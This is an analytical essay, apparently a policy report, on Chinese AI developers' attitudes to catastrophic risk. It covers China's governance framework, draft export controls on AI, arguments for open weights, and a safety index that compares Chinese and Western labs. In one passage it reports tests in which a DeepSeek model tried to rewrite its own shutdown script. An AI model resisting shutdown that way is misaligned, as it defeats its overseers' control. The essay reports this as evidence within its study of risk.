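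The scope has widened each time. In a state television interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that version 1.0 concentrated on faults in AI systems and risks in their use. Version 2.0 added basic principles for trustworthy AI and wider consequences, such as effects on employment and ethics. Version 3.0 pays most attention to AI agents, because their actions can directly affect the physical world.

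Parts of the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) resemble the work of a Western safety institute. The preface warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, describes models that are beginning to improve themselves, and raises the question of whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed people's ability to foresee and control it. Separate appendices give principles for grading risks and a framework for managing the risks of agents. Chinese developers can therefore no longer say that their government dismisses runaway AI as an unrealistic foreign worry.

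Version 3.0 calls for stronger security in the open-source ecosystem and its supply chains. The television interviewer said it also draws red lines for downloading and using open models. Such rules address what people do with weights after release. They can help a Chinese company that builds on someone else's model, but they do little to restrain a criminal in another country, and they apply only after the developer has made the irreversible decision to publish.

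The framework is not law, so it does not legally require developers to run dangerous-capability evaluations before publishing weights. Wen called it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge a company, and suggested that a company might win users' trust by following it. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina that China regulates applications of AI in detail but places few requirements on the underlying models. Lu says officials treated the safety of Chinese models as a distant concern while those models lagged. If so, officials judged the models too weak to worry about, as some people say the companies did.

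### The export controls of October 2026

China proposed its first detailed controls on exports of advanced AI on 16 October 2026. The draft would add 40 technologies to the country's export catalogue, 23 of them related to AI, and divides them into prohibited and restricted groups. Companies would need a licence to export the restricted ones. The commerce ministry invited comments until 15 November. In the meantime, companies had to register certain transfers, such as licensing a listed technology to a foreign user, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

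The draft's effect on a model depends on how foreigners get access to it. The commerce ministry described the following treatment in its published answers to questions about the draft.

| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or a light version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| The developer publishes it as open source | Automatic licence or similar, almost as soon as the company applies |
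| The technology is already public | Outside the controls |
| The developer installs it on its own cloud abroad | Inside the controls, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Other local installation abroad | Inside the controls |

A company that installed a restricted model for one foreign bank could therefore face closer review than a company that published the same model for anyone, including criminals, to download. This is easier to explain if the ministry mainly wants to stop valuable technology from leaving through private deals while keeping the benefits of open source, because it makes little sense as a way to prevent misuse.

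The ministry does give misuse as one of its reasons. It says that AI which writes and alters malicious software by itself could threaten infrastructure, defence and government systems, and could harm other countries too if criminals obtained it. It proposes to prohibit exports of this technology. In its answers, the ministry does not say whether the prohibition would cover a general-purpose model that happens to write good malware. If it did, an automatic licence presumably could not be used to export the model.

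Other parts of the draft have more to do with secrecy. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or important government systems. It would also address biological danger by prohibiting exports of technology for working with pathogens, but the ministry's answers mention no test of how much an AI model could help someone use that technology.

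The companies were soon reassured. On 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had won state approval for global use of their models (AsiaOne, *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use*, 2026). It added that AI companies could continue to commercialise their products "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). In July, regulators had reportedly been asking companies whether foreigners should still be able to download Chinese weights at all, so the October draft was mild by comparison.

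### Whether Beijing has made up its mind

Webster argues that the Chinese government has not decided how to balance openness against control. Officials could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so they evidently did not regard any of those releases as an unacceptable risk. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because the state already watches domestic networks closely and the best models need expensive hardware. They might reconsider after a cyberattack on Chinese systems or a demonstration that a model could help someone create a new pathogen. Even then, they could require safer training data or better refusals instead of prohibiting open weights.

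Several Chinese experts told Webster that being behind has an advantage, because if powerful AI produces some unexpected danger, American companies will probably encounter it first and Beijing will have time to block its own companies' next releases. This strategy is reasonable for a country that is well behind, but the gap in general ability has shrunk to about three months. The strategy also depends on American companies noticing the danger and telling others. Some dangers, such as those from model copies that outsiders have modified, might never appear first at a company that keeps its weights private.

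The evidence that firmer rules are coming consists of proposals and meetings. In May 2026 Chen Bing of Nankai University presented a version of the tiered approach at a roundtable of the Supreme People's Court, with registration for ordinary open models and export controls on frontier ones. Another scholar, Huang Li, has called for a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help make biological or chemical weapons. Cheung and Wang report that the commerce ministry has met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. By late July the same CCTV-affiliated account was explaining the idea of tiers to the general public.

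These views conflict less than they seem to. The October draft already sorts AI technology into rough tiers, leaving most of it unrestricted, restricting some and prohibiting the rest. It does not specify which tier a very capable open-weight model belongs in, and Webster thinks Beijing has postponed that decision.

Kotasthane and colleagues expect gradual restrictions on publishing weights from about late 2028. Beijing might let companies sell hosted access immediately but delay the weights by six months, or require licences for models above some level of ability. In their account, such restrictions become attractive when a handful of companies dominate the Chinese market, foreign customers find it hard to switch, and free Chinese models can do little more to reduce American companies' prices. None of these conditions concerns danger, so restrictions imposed for these reasons would be poor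 evidence that officials were worried about misuse, though they may reduce the risk of it.

### Does openness make AI safer?

Some Chinese developers and scholars argue that publishing weights is itself good for safety. The most familiar version of the argument, which DeepSeek makes in its policy, is that openness lets outsiders inspect how a model behaves. Outside tests partly support this. American and British institutes could run Chinese models from the weights, without a company's filters, and report weaknesses the developers had not mentioned.

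If outsiders find a serious problem only after the weights are published, many other people may already have downloaded them. Inspection doesn't always require public weights either. Concordia tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro through an API and learned a good deal about loss of control. ChinaTechNews reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them. DeepSeek could have commissioned such a test while the weights were still private.

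A second argument is that openness protects users from dependence on a foreign company. At a court roundtable, Gu Lingyun of Peking University called open weights in China "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". This independence benefits a hospital that needs its software to keep working during a trade dispute. However, Mandarin generally uses the same word for security and safety, as Webster notes, and this argument concerns the security of the person who holds the model, not the safety of others from what that person might do with it. Gu also raised the problem at the roundtable that nobody can recall weights or trace modified copies.

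A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang in July 2026 that publishing the weights of the most advanced models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run them on a scale that would threaten China's national security. The engineer added that the United States has the computing power but also has stronger models of its own.

The engineer's argument is partly right, because hardware costs exclude many would-be attackers and an American intelligence agency does not need GLM-5.2. But the engineer was considering threats to China, and a gang could do great harm to a hospital in Peru without threatening the Chinese state. The gang could rent the hardware, and it would not need to run the model on a large scale because one copy would be enough for many attempts. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights a month later, which suggests that the company did not consider the argument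 sufficient.

A developer who believes these arguments may publish weights out of concern about AI's dangers, even if the arguments are mistaken. Liu Shengyu's defence of DeepSeek's openness illustrates this.

### Whether these motives leave room for concern

The business reasons for openness are compatible with the companies' safety commitments. The 2024 pledge calls for "appropriate" measures for open-source releases but does not require companies to keep weights private. A company could test a model for a month, publish an honest model card, then release the weights and still keep most of the commercial benefits. It could sell hosted access in the meantime, as Moonshot and Z.ai did. It would lose some attention if a rival published first, and a company short of chips would have to turn customers away for longer. A basic set of tests for cyber and biological abilities need not be expensive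 compared with a training cost of around $200 million.

Commercial motives therefore do much more to explain why companies publish weights than why they publish them without safety results. The missing results have other explanations, such as fear of alarming regulators and investors, or the lack of any rule or customer requiring tests.

A strong business motive to publish weights makes a company's concern about catastrophic risk harder to detect. Suppose, with invented figures, that 98% of indifferent companies and 93% of concerned ones would publish a moderately capable model. Publication would then multiply the odds that a company is indifferent by only 1.05. Withholding the model would be much better evidence, multiplying the odds of concern by 3.5, because 7% of concerned companies would do it and only 2% of indifferent ones. But a large cloud company may have its own commercial reasons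 to stay closed. If 55% of concerned companies of that kind and 50% of indifferent ones would withhold the model, the multiplier falls to 1.1. Outsiders can learn almost as little about Alibaba's attitude from its closed models as they can about Moonshot's from its open ones.

The same motive may also make developers somewhat less likely to worry about catastrophic risk. A company that has grown by publishing weights has a reason to accept the first plausible argument that its models are harmless, and little reason to pay anyone to look for flaws in it. People who consider open weights reckless are less likely to apply for jobs there. Nobody has measured these effects in Chinese companies. Closed developers have similar temptations, since they profit from believing their own safeguards are adequate.

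Deference to regulators creates a different problem, because it can leave nobody responsible for testing a model before its release. A developer may assume that officials will step in if a model is too dangerous. Officials may assume, as Webster's contacts suggested, that the Americans will encounter the danger first. If officials do intervene, they will probably ask whether the release threatens China, so a company that merely follows them would give little weight to people elsewhere.

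The timing of the precautions in 2026 partly fits the explanation that companies were deferring to the government. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights the month after the commerce ministry consulted it about limits on advanced models, and Moonshot's curbs on hacking ability followed the draft export controls. But both companies' models had also become better at hacking, so the timing doesn't show whether the companies acted out of deference or concern about what their models could do.

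DeepSeek's December policy is harder to explain as deference to Beijing. The October draft offered almost immediate licences for open-source releases, and in its answers the ministry did not ask for a red-line analysis or an ethics committee. DeepSeek could have satisfied the existing Chinese rules by applying for a licence, then published its next weights without writing a policy. It may have written one because it expected stricter rules at home or had European regulators in mind.

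## Comparison with American and European developers

Companies in California and Paris also have commercial reasons to publish weights, and few customers require them to test the models first. If these companies provide as little documentation with their releases as Chinese companies do, sparse documentation is poor evidence of a specifically Chinese attitude to catastrophic risk.

### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

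The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, whose fourth edition came out in July 2026. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, graded nine companies in six domains. They had evidence on 37 indicators, collected up to 3 June, and each could decide which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

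| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade in December 2025 | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F |
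| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | F |

The largest gap is between the three leading American laboratories, which average 2.32, and the other six companies. The three Chinese companies average 0.74, almost the same as the 0.77 average of the other three Western companies (Meta, xAI and Mistral). Nine companies are also too few to show much about the effect of nationality. If nationality made no difference to the scores, Western companies would still take all four top places about one time in eight.

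A difference remains in risk assessment, the domain most closely related to catastrophic risk. This domain covers what a company did to test its current flagship model, including dangerous-capability evaluations and outside testing before release. All three Chinese companies failed, as did Mistral, while Meta and xAI did slightly better. The reviewers found little or nothing to assess at the companies that failed.

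In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, Chinese companies had the lowest overall grades, as The Independent reported. In July 2026 they shared the bottom places with xAI and Mistral. Z.ai and DeepSeek both received lower grades than in December, but xAI's grade fell further, and Mistral joined the index in last place. In July 2025 xAI had scored 1.23, Z.ai 0.62 and DeepSeek 0.37. Since then xAI's score has roughly halved, while the other two have risen slightly. The institute has added indicators and companies over that year, so small changes mean little.

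The reviewers' comments are more direct evidence of attitudes than the grades. They considered Mistral, a French company, the most dismissive of the nine about frontier risk, because its leaders consistently play the subject down. The institute wrote that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation, and that leaving existential safety entirely to the government amounted to "complete passivity". That supports the explanation that these companies defer to the state. But the institute gave Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek identically worded advice, so this is a judgement about Chinese developers in general and doesn't show how they differ.

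### What has changed since June

The Future of Life Institute had not replaced this edition by early December 2026, and the edition's evidence on Chinese developers is badly out of date. The institute finished collecting evidence before Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and then GLM-5.3, which had a staged release. The reviewers did not grade Moonshot, so the edition omits the company with the strongest open-weight model and its attempt to limit that model's hacking ability.

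DeepSeek's F for its safety framework is the most clearly outdated of the grades. It received the F because it had published no framework, and the institute advised it to publish one and to explain who makes decisions about safety. DeepSeek did both with its December policy. The policy also has faults that the reviewers found in Western frameworks. They complained that companies rarely set numerical thresholds, that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that Google DeepMind has no clear decision-making authority on frontier safety. As written, DeepSeek's rules look comparable with those that earned Meta a C- and xAI a D. However, the policy disappeared from DeepSeek's website within a day, so a panel would be unlikely to give it full credit.

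The audit of V4 Pro also looks better when compared with Western practice than when judged alone. The reviewers found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and one noted that Anthropic had no independent audit. DeepSeek let Concordia AI design the tests and gave up any veto over the results. However, the reviewers objected that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay their outside testers, and DeepSeek also paid Concordia. Concordia's audit also came out months after the model was available to download, whereas the leading American companies have outsiders test at least some models before release.

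The institute credited Z.ai with a published safety framework in November 2025 but listed it among four companies without one in July 2026. It may have changed its view of what counts as a framework, but the inconsistency is a reason not to put much weight on the difference between Z.ai's D- and a D.

### Western companies that publish weights

Anthropic is a poor comparison for DeepSeek because it does not publish its models' weights. Several Western companies do, and their visible safety work ranges from very thorough to almost none.

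OpenAI did the most thorough testing, on gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues modified the model as a well-funded attacker might. In biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating a threat and let it browse the web. In cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag contests, which are hacking exercises where the player breaks into a system to find hidden text. The modified model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. The tests covered skills that people could add to the model as well as safeguards they could remove. None of the Chinese flagship reports of 2025 includes similar tests.

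OpenAI could have postponed or cancelled gpt-oss without losing its main product, because it earned its money from stronger closed models. Z.ai and Moonshot have no stronger closed models to fall back on. Thinking Machines is a fairer comparison, because it was a young company when it ran similar tests on Inkling.

Meta became known for open weights through Llama and now has an open version of its newer Muse Spark model. The reviewers credited Meta with running more internal and outside evaluations than before, and with paying people to report flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. They thought Meta's safety framework did not adequately address chemical and biological risks, and noted that the company had left out tests for manipulation. Their risk-assessment grade applies to Meta's flagship, so it is only indirect evidence of how carefully Meta checked the open version.

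xAI has published the weights of older Grok models. It has a safety framework, but one reviewer saw "gaping holes" in its evaluations, and the reviewers found no procedure that links a breached threshold to a decision about release. A rule of that kind would not stop anything. Publishing an old model adds less risk than publishing a new one, because other downloadable models have usually caught up, so xAI's habits matter less here than they would if it opened its best model.

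Mistral is the closest Western match for DeepSeek. Both companies were founded in 2023, publish weights and failed in risk assessment. Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments, which require a published safety framework, but the reviewers found none. It did not answer the institute's questionnaire either. Chinese regulation cannot explain Mistral's record, and neither can a reluctance to join schemes run by foreign governments.

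Nvidia publishes a safety card with its Nemotron models. For one of the Nemotron 3 models, it lists a content-safety test covering 13 categories. To pass, the model must score at least 95% overall, with no failures on sexual content involving minors. Nvidia also reviews every answer about suicide and self-harm individually, and runs its safety tests with the model's reasoning switched on and off. Most Chinese developers have not published a pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell what result they would count as a failure. But Nvidia's tests concern harmful content, and resemble Moonshot's red-teaming of Kimi K2 much more than OpenAI's work on gpt-oss.

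The most recent American case is Ergo, which Amazon (2026) launched on 1 December as a "frontier open-weights model". Amazon promoted its coding ability, speed, low price and the control it gives customers over their data. The company had joined the public debate about safety ten weeks earlier, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). In its safety framework, Amazon commits to ensuring that its frontier models do not expose "critical capabilities" that could create severe risks. The framework covers cyberattacks, automated AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Amazon has published assessments of its closed Nova models under this framework.

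Amazon called Ergo a frontier model, so it can hardly argue that the framework does not apply. But the assessment it used for Nova would not be enough, because anyone who downloads Ergo can train away its refusals. The test for Amazon, as for Moonshot, should be whether it measured what the model can do without its refusals and published the results.

Weak documentation is common among companies that publish weights, wherever they are based, which agrees with the review of open-weight models by Paskov and colleagues. But the two most thoroughly documented releases, gpt-oss and Inkling, are both American. Their developers showed in 2025 and 2026 that a company can test for deliberate misuse and still publish the weights, which makes it harder for others to claim that the two are incompatible.

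### Other differences between the companies

Several things besides nationality separate Anthropic from DeepSeek, and the index cannot hold them constant.

The companies also differ in how they release models. The three highest-ranked companies sell access to closed flagship models, while the three Chinese companies and Mistral have all published weights for important models. Some of the indicators suit closed models better. The institute asks whether a company prevents customers from removing safeguards through further training, and whether it marks AI-generated output. A company can do both on its own servers but can hardly enforce either on downloaded copies. A reviewer who marks an open-weight developer down for this may be right about the danger, but the grade then reflects the decision to publish weights as well as how carefully the company prepared for it. Keeping models closed does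 not guarantee a good grade, however, as xAI's F shows.

Capability matters too, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest models and so have the most to test and the most reason to worry about the results. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the institute chose companies for its index in April, and the institute kept it in only because of its research record. On this view, DeepSeek differs from the American leaders partly because it is at an earlier stage.

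Among open-weight developers, however, the same argument counts against the Chinese companies, because their models are mostly the stronger ones. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, Amazon reports 77.9% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 74.2% for Ergo and 69.5% for GLM-5.3. Mistral Large 4 scored 59.1%, Muse Spark Open 56.6% and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra 3.7%. Gupta reports in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 on a broader index of ability and Ergo 38. A model that is much better at programming is likely to be better at hacking, though neither score measures danger. Amazon can say that anyone who wants a more capable model can already download Moonshot's, a defence Moonshot can't make by pointing to Ergo. Equally thin documentation is therefore a more serious failing at Moonshot or Z.ai than at Nvidia or Mistral, even if it comes from the same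 indifference or lack of staff.

A company's age may have some effect on its grades. The three companies that failed overall, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, were all founded in 2023, and a company needs time to hire specialists and build tests. However, Anthropic is only two years older than DeepSeek and leads in five of the six domains. Size seems to matter less than age, since Alibaba has plenty of money and staff but received an F for risk assessment.

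Legal duties also make good Western practice weaker evidence of concern. The institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Governments prompted some of the caution in American releases too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the government asked it to. Without knowing this, an observer could mistake the staged release for the company's own caution.

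Outside audits will soon be harder to interpret for the same reason. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An American company that now hires one will mainly be complying with a government instruction. Sceptics who discount DeepSeek's audit because European law may have prompted it should discount these American audits at least as much.

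The comparison is also difficult because the institute looks mostly for Western forms of disclosure. Half of the ten indicators for information sharing concern voluntary schemes: a G7 reporting process, the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments, the institute's own survey and a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The Chinese pledge of December 2024 is not among them. The institute has tried to correct for this by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each domain. It also suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because they expect binding rules and deal with officials directly.

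When grading companies on current harms, the reviewers relied more on benchmark results and known incidents than on company documents. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C-, DeepSeek and Meta a D-, and xAI and Mistral an F. So some Chinese models behaved better than their developers' documents would suggest. The reviewers also marked Meta and xAI down for scandals in their consumer products, such as Grok's production of sexual images of real people, which partly explains the gap.

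The correction should be limited, because good behaviour on benchmarks is no substitute for dangerous-capability tests, which Chinese rules did not require. The institute also admits that it often cannot distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. This problem affects every company in the index, but it is worst for Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, the companies that did not return the survey.

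### Weakened promises to pause

According to the Future of Life Institute, four leading Western companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI can adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. The reviewers thought that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its pause commitments, and that Meta had also retreated. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have created a lasting replacement.

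The same companies have become more willing to discuss a joint pause. Within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has also expressed support. Each would stop only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. The proposals do not specify what would start or end a pause.

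A company that relaxes a precaution may still care about catastrophe. Anthropic, which has the best grades in the index, has relaxed one, and few people would conclude that it does not care. More plausibly, it still worries but thinks that stopping alone would only give the lead to someone less careful. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek engineer, gave the same explanation for joining the "cruel arms race". Anyone who accepts this explanation for Anthropic should at least consider it for DeepSeek, which is a poorer company.

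Competition, however, explains only some of what Chinese developers do. It is a reason to release a model quickly and to refuse to stop alone, but a much weaker reason to publish nothing about whether the model can help with a pathogen, since Anthropic and OpenAI also face fierce competition and publish such results. Their retreat makes it easier to believe that a worried Chinese company would release a strong model, but does little to explain the missing tests.

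Ranking companies by how far they have retreated from their pledges would also be a mistake, because it would favour those that promised least. Critics could show that Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause because Anthropic had published it. Alibaba has never published such a promise, so it could not be counted as weakening one.

Beliefs about Chinese attitudes have some practical importance because Western companies now attach conditions to a pause. If American executives are sure that Chinese developers would never stop, they have no reason to prepare for a joint pause or to work out how anyone would verify it. The reviewers warned that rules that loosen whenever competitors are careless encourage a race to the bottom. Misjudging Moonshot or DeepSeek could therefore make American companies less careful.

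The retreat also makes new promises less credible, including DeepSeek's. Anthropic had one of the most detailed frameworks in the industry and a long record of publishing safety work, yet it softened its central commitment when competition intensified. DeepSeek has not yet withheld a model under its policy. The policy can also loosen without being amended, because a model's tier drops automatically when a rival publishes a stronger one.
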